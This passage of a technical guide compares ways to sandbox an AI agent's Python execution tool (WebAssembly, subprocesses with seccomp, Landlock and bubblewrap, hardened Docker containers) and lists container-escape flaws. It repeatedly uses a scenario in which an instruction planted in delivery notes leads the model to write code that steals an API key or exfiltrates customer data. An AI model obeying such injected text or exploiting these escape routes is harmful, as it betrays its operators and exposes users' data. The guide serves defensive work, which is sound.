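1. The agent's program starts a WebAssembly runtime and loads the compiled interpreter.
2. It copies in the model's code and the contents of `orders.csv`.
3. The interpreter runs the code as ordinary Python, without guards or rewriting.
4. The agent's program copies out the printed text and discards the interpreter.

Hostile code can inspect every stack frame and use any formatting method, but it can reach only the second interpreter's objects, which don't include the API key unless the developer put it there. A bug such as the one in `except*` might give an attacker full control of the interpreter inside the sandbox, but the attacker would still have to get past the runtime. Some runtimes can also limit memory and stop a program after a set amount of work, so they can end the infinite loops that RestrictedPython cannot.

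Security then depends on the runtime being free of flaws. If it runs inside the agent's process, an attacker who breaks it may reach the agent's memory, so running it in a separate process adds protection. Functions supplied from outside need as much care as the helpers given to RestrictedPython. Pyodide, a widely used version of CPython for WebAssembly, has a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects from the surrounding program. Unless the developer restricts that bridge, sandboxed code can again reach host objects.

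Python usually runs more slowly in WebAssembly than directly on the processor, and libraries with parts written in C need a special build. Pyodide provides these builds for many common packages, including pandas, so a model can write normal data-analysis code without a developer having to approve each method.

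## A separate process for each call

In the subprocess tier, the agent's program starts a new process for each call to `run_python`, so it can stop the endless loops that RestrictedPython cannot. The model's code can also use pandas without restrictions. But in its simplest form, this tier lets the code reach every file, environment variable and network service that the agent can.

### What happens during a call

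A minimal version of the tool needs only a few lines:

```python
import subprocess, sys, tempfile
from pathlib import Path

def run_python(code):
    script = Path(tempfile.mkdtemp()) / "task.py"
    script.write_text(code)
    result = subprocess.run([sys.executable, str(script)],
                            capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=30)
    return result.stdout + result.stderr
```

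Each call goes through four steps:

1. The agent's program writes the model's code to a file in a new temporary folder.
2. It asks the kernel for a child process. Linux in effect duplicates the agent's process, then replaces the duplicate's program and memory with a fresh Python interpreter.
3. The interpreter runs the file. Anything the code prints goes back to the agent's program through a *pipe*, a channel between two processes.
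4. When the child exits, the agent's program returns the text to the model. If 30 seconds pass first, `subprocess.run` kills the child and raises an error.

Without the replacement in step 2, the child process keeps a copy of the agent's memory, including any secrets in it. Python's `multiprocessing` module skipped this replacement by default on Linux before version 3.14.

The effect of a timeout also depends on which function the developer uses. According to Python's *subprocess* documentation, `run` kills the child process when time runs out, but the lower-level `communicate` only raises an error and leaves the child running.

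Because the child has its own memory, its code cannot reach the agent's conversation or functions by following references. If the child crashes, the agent normally keeps running. Each call also gets a clean interpreter, so code that tampers with a loaded Python module cannot affect the next call. The model's variables are also lost between calls, so it has to load `orders.csv` again each time.

### What the child inherits

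The child process inherits the agent's user account, environment variables, working directory and network access. Python closes the agent's open files and connections in the child, except for standard input, output and error. The child therefore cannot use a database connection the agent already has open, but it can open a new one if it finds the login.

Suppose the instruction in the delivery notes leads the model to write code that steals the API key. `import os` now works, the key is in the child's environment, and nothing prevents the code from sending it to an outside address. This takes far less than 30 seconds, so the timeout doesn't help. If the model had written an endless loop by mistake, the agent's program would have killed the child process at the time limit and continued.

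A plain subprocess protects better than a careful RestrictedPython setup against runaway code (attack 1) and tampering with the agent's memory (attack 2). It is weaker against reading secrets (attack 3), changing host files (attack 4) and sending data out (attack 5). The code can also make any system call that the account allows, so it has more ways to attack the kernel (attack 7).

The protection against attack 2 has a gap too. Linux has debugging functions that let one process read and change another's memory, and the basic permission check is whether both processes belong to the same user. Ubuntu and some other distributions normally let a process debug only its own descendants, which prevents the child from attaching to the agent. Even then, a process can usually read the environment variables that another of the same user's processes started with.

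An agent can protect itself against such inspection. Before its main program starts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes steps to prevent debugging and memory dumps, according to a description of its source code by Agent Safehouse, an open-source sandbox project for macOS.

### Python filters inside the child

A developer might try to fill these gaps by putting a Python filter inside the child process. The agent framework PraisonAI does this by default. Its code tool starts a subprocess, gives the model's code a reduced set of built-in functions and rejects programs that use certain attribute names.

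CVE-2026-39888 arose because the list of blocked names was incomplete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026), the subprocess mode blocked 11 names, while the mode that ran code directly in the agent's process blocked more than 30. The shorter list omitted attributes that lead from an error to the stack frames of running functions. Hostile code could use these attributes to recover Python's full set of built-in functions and then run any command. The flaw has a severity of 9.9 out of 10, and PraisonAI's developers fixed it in version 1.5.115.

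In the OSV advisory's analysis, the hostile code reaches unrestricted functions inside the child process, not the agent's memory. OSV's description of the process isolation as bypassed is therefore misleading. The code did not need to leave the child, which already had the user's full access to files and the network. The suggested fixes all extend the filter, so if it misses another name, the consequences could be the same.

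HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to test language models. Its test program runs each answer in a separate process with a time limit and a temporary folder. Before the answer runs, a function called `reliability_guard` disables Python functions that could delete files, kill other processes or start new ones. A comment in the code warns that the function is "NOT a security sandbox" and that nobody should blindly run model-generated code outside one.

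The guard helps prevent accidents, such as a wrong answer that calls a function to delete a folder. It would not stop hostile code, because disabling a Python function does not disable the system call behind it.

### An emptied environment and a temporary folder

More reliable hardening changes what the child receives and what the kernel lets it do. The simplest measure is to pass an `env` dictionary, which replaces the inherited environment variables and keeps the API key out of the child's environment (attack 3). The dictionary must include any variables the code needs. Agent Zone's *Agent Sandboxing*, an anonymous guide for developers, passes only `PATH`, which lists the folders to search for programs, and `HOME`, which points to a sandbox folder.

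Emptying the child's environment does not protect logins saved in configuration files. The child may still be able to read the agent's starting environment, as described above. Network access is also unaffected. According to OSV, PraisonAI's child could still make outbound connections with an emptied environment.

The `cwd` setting determines the folder the child process starts in. If the agent's program copies `orders.csv` into the temporary folder and starts the child there, code that opens `orders.csv` without a path changes only the copy (attack 4). Deleting the folder after the call removes any files left inside it (attack 6). This protects well against accidents, but `cwd` doesn't confine the child to the folder, so code that uses a full path can still overwrite the original.

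### Limits on processor time, memory, files and processes

Linux lets a process limit its own use of resources, and its descendants inherit those limits. An ordinary process can lower a hard limit but cannot raise it again. Agent Zone suggests four values, which help against attack 1:

| Resource | Limit | What happens at the limit | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 30 seconds | The kernel kills the process | Sleeping or waiting, which uses almost no processor time |
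| Memory | 512 MB | Requests for more fail, usually with a Python `MemoryError` | Using another 512 MB in each further process |
| File size | 10 MB | The write fails and Python raises an error | Filling the disk with many smaller files |
| Number of processes | 50 | Attempts to start another fail | Running 50 processes at once |

The first three limits apply to each process separately, so fifty processes could together use up to 25 GB of memory and 25 minutes of processor time. Limiting their combined use requires *control groups*, a kernel feature that Docker relies on.

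Agent Zone describes the last limit as a maximum of 50 child processes, but Linux counts all of the user account's processes and threads. If the agent's account already has more than 50, the child cannot start any more. The limit does not apply to root, the administrator account. It works best when the model's code runs under its own account.

Data analysis may need a higher memory limit. The limit counts all the address space a process reserves, used or not, and the numerical libraries that pandas depends on can reserve a lot.

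Output needs a limit too, because with `capture_output=True` the agent's program stores everything the child prints in its own memory. A child that prints endlessly can exhaust the agent's memory without exceeding its own memory limit. The Python documentation advises against buffering large or unlimited output this way. The developer can instead send the output to a file, where the 10 MB limit applies, and return only the beginning to the model.

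Agent Zone sets the limits with `preexec_fn`, a function that Python calls in the child process just before it runs the new program. The Python documentation warns that this is unsafe in a program with several threads, because the child could freeze before the new program starts. Agents that serve several users at once often use threads. A safer method is to start a small launcher program that sets the limits on itself and then runs the model's code.

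### Stopping everything the code started

When the timeout expires, `subprocess.run` kills only the process it started. Any processes the model's code started can keep running and use up resources (attack 1) or interfere with a later call (attack 6).

Setting `start_new_session=True` puts the child in a new process group, which its descendants normally join. The agent's program can then kill the whole group. It should do this after every call, not just after a timeout, because hostile code can start a background process and then finish normally. `subprocess.run` doesn't kill the group, so the developer has to use the lower-level `Popen` interface.

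Code can still leave the process group by starting another session. A process *namespace* gives a set of processes its own view of the processes on the machine. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, including any that left the group.

### A separate user account

When the child runs under an account with few privileges, the kernel's ordinary file permissions limit which files it can use. The child can no longer read the agent's private configuration files (attack 3), change files that belong to the agent (attack 4) or inspect the agent's process (attack 2). It can still read any file that all users can read, so the developer needs to check the permissions on `orders.csv` and every file containing a secret.

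Python's `user` setting runs the child process under a different account, but the agent's program needs administrator rights to use it. The child also keeps the agent's additional group memberships unless the developer clears them with `extra_groups=()`. Python's maintainers documented this requirement in April 2026. Agent Zone switches to the unprivileged account `nobody` when the agent runs as root, but doesn't set `extra_groups`.

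A separate account can also help block the network (attack 5), because a firewall can apply rules to one account. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that OpenAI adopted this solution after a weaker attempt. The first prototype used environment variables to direct network traffic to a dead address and put fake versions of some connection programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says it was never designed to withstand hostile code.

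Windows Firewall could not apply a rule only to the restricted commands while they ran under the user's own account. Codex therefore creates two local accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. The user has to grant administrator rights during setup.

OpenAI's setup program gives the new Windows accounts read access to the user's personal folder because Codex needs to read the user's code and tools. This gives up some protection against attack 3, since a new account normally cannot read another user's personal folder.

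### seccomp, Landlock and bubblewrap

Linux can also restrict a child without giving it a new account, by using a *seccomp* filter to limit which system calls it may make. If the child makes a forbidden call, the kernel can return an error or kill it. Descendants inherit the filter, and the code cannot remove it.

For `run_python`, a seccomp filter could stop the code from creating network sockets, which a program needs to open a connection. The code could then steal the key but not send it out directly (attack 5). Blocking rarely used system calls also exposes less of the kernel to attack 7. But seccomp is poorly suited to protecting particular files, because the filter can check only the numbers passed to the kernel, and a file name is passed as a memory address.

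*Landlock* fills this gap. A process gives the kernel a list of the folders it needs and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel blocks other file access by that process and its descendants. This requires no administrator rights. The launcher could allow the child to read the Python installation and to read and write the temporary folder. The code could then neither read the agent's configuration files (attack 3) nor change the original `orders.csv` (attack 4).

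*bubblewrap* is a launcher that uses namespaces to give a child process its own view of the machine. It can show the child only the folders it needs, make some of them read-only and provide a network with no route out. The child cannot see a configuration file that bubblewrap leaves out. A private view of running processes also prevents the child from inspecting the agent (attack 2). bubblewrap can also load a seccomp filter, so the two are often used together.

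These measures work only if the host permits them. Without administrator rights, bubblewrap needs to create a user namespace, which Ubuntu 24.04 restricts by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, recommends exempting bubblewrap instead of lifting the restriction for every program. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classes bubblewrap and Landlock as shared-kernel isolation because the confined code still relies on the host's kernel.

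### How current coding agents confine commands

Coding agents have to run commands on a developer's own computer, where they need access to real projects and tools. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both offer process-level sandboxes, which use Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS.

In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. It now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. The main defaults described in the two companies' documentation are:

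| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Files that commands can change | Working folder and a temporary folder, with protected exceptions | Workspace and temporary folders, with protected exceptions |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, including saved logins | Nearly the whole computer |
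| Network | Through a proxy, to domains that the user or a policy allows | Off |

Both products thus restrict changing files much more than reading them. Claude Code also passes environment variables to sandboxed commands unless the user lists them for removal, and it has no built-in list of credentials to block. The code could therefore read the API key in the running example, and the network rules would be the main protection. Those rules do not stop the code from leaking the key through its printed output.

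Anthropic warns that file and network restrictions depend on each other. Without network restrictions, a compromised agent could send out private login keys. Without file restrictions, it could alter other programs on the computer to gain network access.

The protected exceptions address a form of attack 6 in which a hostile command edits the agent's settings so that a later session runs code outside the sandbox. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing its configuration, shell startup files and certain Git files. Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only.

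Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which let programs on the same computer communicate. These sockets often appear as files and can remain reachable when the network is off. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives access to the host.

Some commands can still run without confinement. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, although an administrator can configure it not to start instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside. The user's permission settings determine whether the rerun needs approval, and another setting turns these retries off. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. File-editing tools and add-on servers run outside it unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

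When a coding agent runs inside Docker, the container may block the operations that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to configure the container to provide the isolation and to turn off Codex's own sandbox. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this situation, which Anthropic recommends only when the container already provides enough protection.

Many developers may not use a sandbox at all. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

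OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends stronger isolation for developers who build their own agents. It advises running workloads in environments such as virtual machines and separating users whose data must not mix. For Codex on Windows, Wiesen rejected a disposable virtual machine partly because the agent needs to work directly with the user's files and tools. The data-analysis agent doesn't need that access, since `run_python` requires only a copy of `orders.csv` and some Python libraries. Its developer can therefore block far more than the developer of a coding agent can, including all other private files and the entire network.

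## A fresh Docker container for each execution

To confine a subprocess well, a developer has to combine user accounts, resource limits, seccomp and bubblewrap by hand. Docker, a widely used program for running *containers*, applies similar restrictions with one command. Its default settings don't block several of the eight attacks, and blocking those takes about ten extra settings.

### What a container is made of

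A container is one or more processes running on the host's kernel. According to Docker's *Running containers*, it has its own file system, networking and process tree. Its files come from an *image*, a saved file system that might hold Python and pandas. The Docker *daemon*, a background program that normally runs as root, starts the container and has the kernel restrict it in four ways.

*Namespaces* limit what the code can access. The code can list only the container's own processes, so it cannot find the agent's process or read its memory (attack 2). It gets the image's files instead of the host's, so it cannot reach saved logins (attack 3) or the original `orders.csv` (attack 4). The container also has its own network interfaces, but Docker connects them to the outside by default, so attack 5 remains possible.

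*Control groups* limit the memory, processor capacity and number of processes that the whole container can use (attack 1). With a limit of 512 MB, all the container's processes share that amount, whereas each process in the subprocess tier had its own 512 MB. Docker creates a control group for every container but sets no memory or processor limit unless the developer specifies one.

*Capabilities* are the powers that make up root's authority, such as loading a kernel module or changing a file's owner. Docker lists 41 and lets a container keep 14 by default. It withholds the rest, including mounting file systems, tracing other processes and setting the clock. Root inside a container is therefore weaker than root on the host, but it can still ignore file permissions, switch to other user accounts, create device files and send raw network packets. A program that adds up sales needs none of these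 powers, and Docker recommends removing every capability a program doesn't explicitly require.

The fourth restriction is a *seccomp* filter on system calls. Docker says its default profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. That figure is probably out of date, because the page that gives it also lists 55 significant blocked calls, some of them blocked only for certain uses. Many of these calls affect things that namespaces do not separate, such as the system clock and the kernel's store of keys. Others are blocked because of past flaws. For example, Docker blocks `io_uring`, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could exploit flaws in it to break out of containers. Docker describes the profile as only "moderately protective", since it has to work with a wide range of programs.

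### One execution from start to finish

A call to `run_python` has five steps:

1. *Prepare.* The agent's program creates a new folder on the host and puts the model's code and a copy of `orders.csv` in it.
2. *Create.* Docker makes a container from a fixed image and adds the folder as read-only.
3. *Run.* Python runs the code inside the container.
4. *Collect.* Docker passes the printed text to the agent's program, which returns a limited amount of it to the model.
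5. *Destroy.* Docker deletes the container, and the agent's program deletes the folder.

Step 2 can fix the image by using its *digest*, a checksum of the image's contents that always refers to the same image. A name such as `analysis:latest` isn't enough, because it can refer to a different image next week.

If the container has no network, the image must already contain every library the model might need. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead gave models Docker containers with internet access, all started from one image of about 1.1 GB that held Python and basic scientific libraries. The models installed anything else they needed as they worked. In a chemistry task, one model used the network to install Java and then a library that converts compound names into molecular structures.

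Cheng and colleagues say the container's isolation from the host makes it safe to run the models' code. This is reasonable for benchmark questions, which contain nothing worth stealing, but if the container held customer records, the same open network would permit attack 5.

Step 4 is simple for text. For a chart or a new spreadsheet, the developer has to add a writable output folder used only for that call.

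Docker has no setting that limits how long a container can run. The `--stop-timeout` option only sets how long Docker waits between sending a container the stop signal and killing it. The agent's program therefore needs its own timer, and must have Docker remove the container by name when time runs out. Killing the `docker run` command is not enough, because the Docker daemon started the container and can keep it running.

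### What can outlive the container

Destroying the container deletes everything the code changed in its file system, and the kernel kills any process still running inside. The next call starts from the same image, so an altered library or a leftover background process can't affect it (attack 6).

By default, Docker keeps a container and its file system on the host after the container exits. This makes debugging easier, and `docker start` can restart the container with all its earlier changes. With the `--rm` flag, Docker deletes the container when it exits.

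Even with `--rm`, attack 6 can return through storage or containers that several calls share:

- *Named volumes.* A volume is storage that Docker manages outside the container. `--rm` deletes volumes that have no name and keeps those that do.
- *Writable host folders.* Anything the code saves there is still on the host for the next call.
- *Package caches.* Developers sometimes share a folder of downloaded packages between calls to save time. Hostile code could replace a package with an altered copy, which a later call would then import. Making the cache read-only prevents this.
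- *Reused containers.* Starting a container takes time, so an operator may keep one running and send it several calls.

Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends a separate sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination between them. The paper, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, presents a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers on many machines. Session sandboxes protect users from each other, but calls within one session still share files. If a user analyses a stranger's spreadsheet and then the company's accounts, code from the first task can interfere with the second. A fresh container for each call prevents that but requires reloading the data every time.

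### The full command

The following command runs one call with the settings that `run_python` needs:

```bash
docker run --rm --name call-0412 --pull never \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
  --cpus 1 \
  --pids-limit 100 \
  --log-driver none \
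  --mount type=bind,source=/srv/calls/0412,target=/work,readonly \
  --workdir /work \
  analysis@sha256:DIGEST python task.py
```

`--name` lets the agent's program remove the container when time runs out, and `--workdir` sets the starting folder. `--pull never` makes the call fail if the image is missing, so Docker doesn't download it. The other flags each work against particular attacks:

| Flag | Effect | Attack |
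|---|---|---|
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when it exits | 6 |
| `--network none` | Leaves no route to other machines | 5 |
| `--read-only` | Prevents changes to the container's own file system, which takes up space on the host's disk | 1, 6 |
| `--tmpfs` | Provides 64 MB of temporary space in memory, which disappears with the container | 1, 6 |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes the 14 remaining capabilities | 4, 7 |
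| `no-new-privileges` | Stops programs such as `sudo` from raising the code's privileges | 4, 7 |
| `--user` | Runs the code under an unprivileged account number | 4, 7 |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap` | Limits the whole container to 512 MB | 1 |
| `--cpus` | Limits it to the capacity of one processor | 1 |
| `--pids-limit` | Limits it to 100 processes and threads | 1 |
| `--log-driver none` | Stops Docker from also saving the output in a log | 1 |
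| `--mount ... readonly` | Lets the code read the call's folder but not change it | 4 |

The three privilege flags provide overlapping protection. The code starts without root's powers, and `no-new-privileges` blocks the usual ways of gaining them. If the code still becomes root inside the container, it has no capabilities to use. According to Red Hat's *secure your containers one weird trick*, code cannot regain capabilities dropped before the container started, even by running a program that normally grants extra privileges.

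Setting only `--memory 512m` allows the container 512 MB of memory plus another 512 MB of swap, which is disk space used as extra memory. `--memory-swap` sets the total of both, so setting it to 512 MB as well leaves no swap. `--cpus` limits how fast the code can use the processor but not its total running time, so an endless loop would still run until the timer expires.

Docker also offers the per-user process limit from the subprocess tier, as `--ulimit nproc`. According to Docker, containers running under the same user ID share one limit, whereas `--pids-limit` applies to each container separately.

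`--read-only` does not cover folders added with `--mount`, so each one needs its own `readonly` option. The account set with `--user` must also have permission to read these folders. Python's `mkdtemp`, which the subprocess version used, creates folders that only their owner can open.

Blocking attacks 2 and 3 requires no flag. Namespaces hide the agent's process and files, and Docker doesn't pass the agent's environment variables to the container. It sets only a few of its own, such as `HOME` and `PATH`. But a developer can easily undo this protection, because `-e API_KEY` without a value copies the key from the environment where the command runs.

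Podala Narasimha recommends nearly the same settings for Kubernetes. His example sandbox has a non-root user, a read-only file system, no capabilities, an image pinned by digest and limits on processor, memory and storage. He also replaces the standard container with one more strongly isolated from the host's kernel. He reports no measured attack rates, so his design is evidence of what practitioners recommend but not of how often it stops attacks.

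### The same call without the flags

A developer in a hurry might add the agent's data folder directly and leave everything else at its default:

```bash
docker run --mount type=bind,source=/srv/agent/data,target=/work \
  --workdir /work analysis python task.py
```

The code now runs as root with 14 Linux capabilities, unrestricted network access and no limit on memory or processor use. It can also write to the data folder, because Docker mounts folders as writable by default.

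Suppose the instruction in the delivery notes again leads the model to write code that tries to steal the API key. The theft fails under both commands because the key is not in the container. But the two commands differ a great deal if the attacker asks for something else.

With the short command, the code can send every row of `orders.csv` to an outside address. It can connect to the internal database and try any login it finds in the data folder. It can overwrite the original `orders.csv`, even if the file belongs to another account, because root in the container may ignore file permissions. A buggy program that keeps adding to a list can use up the host's memory and crash the agent too.

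With the full command, the attempts to connect and to change `orders.csv` fail immediately. The kernel kills the process building the runaway list at 512 MB. The code can still print the customer records, which the agent's program returns to the model, and the model may include them in its answer (attack 8). The code can also make several hundred kinds of system call, any of which may have a flaw (attack 7).

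Docker considers its containers "quite secure" by default, especially if the processes inside don't run as root. The defaults do protect the host quite well from an ordinary web server, which has to accept connections and which its operator mostly trusts. But they are unsuitable for code that a model wrote after reading untrusted text, if only because they leave the network open.

### Mistakes that cancel the isolation

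Three settings can give code in a container control of the host without any flaw in Docker or the kernel.

The most serious is passing in the *Docker socket*, the file through which programs send commands to the daemon. The daemon runs as root and will, on request, start a container with any host folder inside it. Code that can use the socket therefore has full control of the host, whatever restrictions apply to its own container. Docker has a flag, `--use-api-socket`, that passes in the socket along with the necessary login details.

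Developers who give the agent's container access to the Docker socket usually do so because the agent needs a way to start more containers for `run_python`. The sandbox stays intact as long as the container that runs the model's code doesn't get the socket, but anyone who takes over the agent also takes over the host. Running the agent directly on the host under an account in the `docker` group is no better. Docker warns that membership grants root-level privileges, which an injected instruction could use if it reached a shell tool outside the sandbox.

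One remedy is to put a small launcher program between the agent and the daemon. Docker advises web services that create containers to check their parameters carefully, so that a malicious user cannot make Docker create arbitrary containers. The launcher should therefore accept only code and data from the model, and set the image, the folders and every flag itself.

*Privileged mode* is the second mistake. The `--privileged` flag restores all capabilities, turns off the default seccomp profile and other kernel security rules, and gives access to every device on the host, including its disks. It exists for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker. Docker states that a privileged container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. If a program needs one extra capability, the developer can add just that one instead.

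The third is a *writable host folder* that contains something important. If the folder holds the agent's source code, hostile code can edit it, and the agent will run the altered version the next time it starts (attacks 4 and 6). If it is a system folder and the container runs as root, hostile code can change the host's configuration.

An operator with many developers can block some of these mistakes centrally. Podala Narasimha uses a built-in Kubernetes policy that rejects containers that are privileged, mount host folders or share the host's namespaces. He calls these the most direct routes from a compromised container to the host.

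### Rootless mode and user namespaces

In a standard installation, root inside a container has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host. Capabilities and namespaces limit what the container's root user can do, but if one of them fails, the code may be able to act as root on the host.

A *user namespace* gives the container its own user IDs, so root (ID 0) inside the container maps to an unprivileged user outside it. Docker supports this but leaves it off by default. Even when it is on, the Docker daemon still runs as root.

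In rootless mode, both the Docker daemon and the containers run inside a user namespace without root privileges on the host, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*. The host must reserve at least 65,536 user IDs for the user who runs the daemon. Root inside the container maps to that user, and the container's other users map to the reserved IDs.

Neither arrangement makes an escape much harder. They reduce what an attacker gains when something else has already failed:

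| What fails | Standard Docker | User namespace only | Rootless mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code running as container root escapes | Root on the host | An unprivileged account number | The daemon's user account |
| A writable system folder is in the container | Container root can change root's files | It cannot | It cannot |
| The Docker socket is in the container | Root on the host | Root on the host | The daemon's user account |
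| An attacker takes over the daemon | Root on the host | Root on the host | The daemon's user account |

In rootless mode, if the daemon and the agent run under the same account, escaped code may be able to read the agent's files, including the API key, without becoming root. Running the daemon under a separate account avoids this. The `--user` flag is still useful, because it runs the code under one of the reserved user IDs, which normally owns no files on the host. None of these measures protects against a flaw that gives the attacker control of the kernel.

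Rootless mode can also weaken the protection against attack 1. According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode ignores `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` unless the host uses both systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, and version 2 of control groups. Even then, ordinary users can typically set only the memory and process limits until an administrator changes the configuration. If `docker info` shows `none` as the "Cgroup Driver", the full command above will run without its resource limits.

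## What containers leave open by sharing the kernel

The full command above blocks most of the eight attacks, but it relies on the host's kernel, which handles the container's system calls, and on *runc*, the program Docker uses to set up each container. A serious flaw in either can let code escape (attack 7) even when the developer has set every flag correctly.

### Why the kernel and runc matter so much

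The agent and every container share the host's kernel. If the kernel mishandles even one system call, hostile code may be able to change the kernel's memory, including its records of what each process is allowed to do.

runc does its work before the model's code starts:

1. The Docker daemon sends a description of the container to *containerd*, a program that manages containers, which passes it to runc.
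2. runc, normally running as root, asks the kernel for new namespaces.
3. It assembles the container's file system and hides certain kernel files from it.
4. It drops capabilities, loads the seccomp filter and switches to the account set with `--user`.
5. It hands over to the program in the container, here Python.

Until step 4, runc has root privileges while it handles files from an image that someone else may have prepared. An attacker who controls those files may be able to misdirect runc.

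In the running example, code that escaped the container as root could read the API key from the agent's memory, overwrite the original `orders.csv` and use the host's network connection. Attacks 2 to 5 would be possible again, despite `--network none`.

### Flaws published in 2025 and 2026

The last column gives a measure that would have helped on an unpatched machine.

| Flaw | Component | Consequence | Fix | Helpful measure |
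|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 | runc | Full escape or host crash | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 | Non-root user with `no-new-privileges`, or a user namespace |
| CVE-2025-52881 | runc | Full escape or host crash | Same versions | Rootless mode |
| CVE-2025-9074 | Docker Desktop | Control of other containers, access to the user's files | Docker Desktop 4.44.3 | `--network none` |
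| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Attacker's code runs with elevated permissions | Toolkit 1.17.8 | Not installing the toolkit |
| CVE-2026-53488 and four others | containerd | Host takeover, among others | Updated containerd | Restricting who may create containers |
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Kernel | Altered files on the host and in other containers | Kernel update | Profiles in Docker Engine 29.4.3 |
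| CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500 (Dirty Frag) | Kernel | Root on the host | Kernel update | Default seccomp profile, for the first only |
| CVE-2026-46300 (Fragnesia) | Kernel | Root on the host | Kernel update | Non-root user and default seccomp profile, in part |
| CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock) | Kernel | Root on the host | Linux 7.1 | None known |

### Flaws in the software around the container

Linux presents many kernel settings as files in the `/proc` folder, and runc is supposed to keep containers from writing to the dangerous ones. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, describes three ways around this protection. The first two involved how runc hides files and how it sets up the container's console. The third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) confirms all three and traces the third to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

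The `--user` and `no-new-privileges` flags protect against the first two flaws, because ordinary file permissions prevent a non-root account from writing to these files. They don't prevent the third, in which runc itself writes to the files. Rootless mode blocks most of those writes by taking away runc's root powers. AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel systems that apply extra access rules to programs, help little because the third flaw can bypass them.

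According to Sarai, all three attacks require a container with a custom arrangement of mounted files. An attacker would supply this through a malicious image or *Dockerfile*, the recipe for building an image. In `run_python`, the developer fixes the image and the folders, so the model's code can't choose them. An agent that builds images from Dockerfiles written by the model would have been exposed. Switching to another runtime was no solution, because at least two of runc's competitors had similar flaws.

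Docker Desktop, the edition for personal computers, runs containers inside a virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw there normally gains control of only that virtual machine. CVE-2025-9074 made it possible to bypass this protection. According to Docker's security announcements, a malicious container could reach the Docker engine and start more containers, even without the Docker socket mounted. On Windows, an attacker could sometimes mount the host's drive with the user's permissions, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9074*, which rates the flaw's severity at 9.3. Docker's optional Enhanced Container Isolation didn't prevent the attack. The container reached the engine over Docker's internal network, so `--network none` should have blocked it.

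Docker fixed several more flaws in Docker Desktop in 2026. Two, fixed in April, allowed code in a container to run on the host through Model Runner, a feature for running language models locally. Another, fixed in August, affected `docker container cp`, which a developer might use to copy a finished chart out of a container.

NVIDIA's toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. It runs some setup steps with elevated permissions, and CVE-2025-23266 let an attacker run code during those steps. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 and classes it as an untrusted search path, meaning a program may load code from a location an attacker controls. Rewterz's *NVIDIA Toolkit Bug Enables Code Execution* (2025) lists versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 1.17.8 as the fixed version. Ordinary pandas code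 doesn't use a graphics processor, so a host that only runs `run_python` doesn't need the toolkit.

Google Cloud listed the containerd flaws in its June 2026 bulletins for GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. Exploiting them requires permission to create *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. The model's code normally doesn't have this permission, but an agent that starts its own sandboxes on Kubernetes does, so anyone who took over that agent could have used the flaws to take over the host.

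### Flaws in the kernel

The Copy Fail flaw affected kernels released since 2017. The kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory and shares them among all containers. Copy Fail let an ordinary user change those copies, so code in one container could alter a program that the host or another container was about to run.

Docker (2026) explains that an attacker needed only a socket for the kernel's encryption functions, and Docker's default profiles allowed such sockets. Running as a non-root user without capabilities therefore didn't prevent the attack. `--network none` didn't either, because these sockets don't need a network.

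Researchers disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April 2026, and attack code became public before many Linux distributions had a patch. Two days later, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was circulating. Docker's first attempt to block the socket also cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Its second attempt used AppArmor and SELinux, so hosts with neither remained partly exposed. According to Docker, Ubuntu still had no kernel patch on 27 May.

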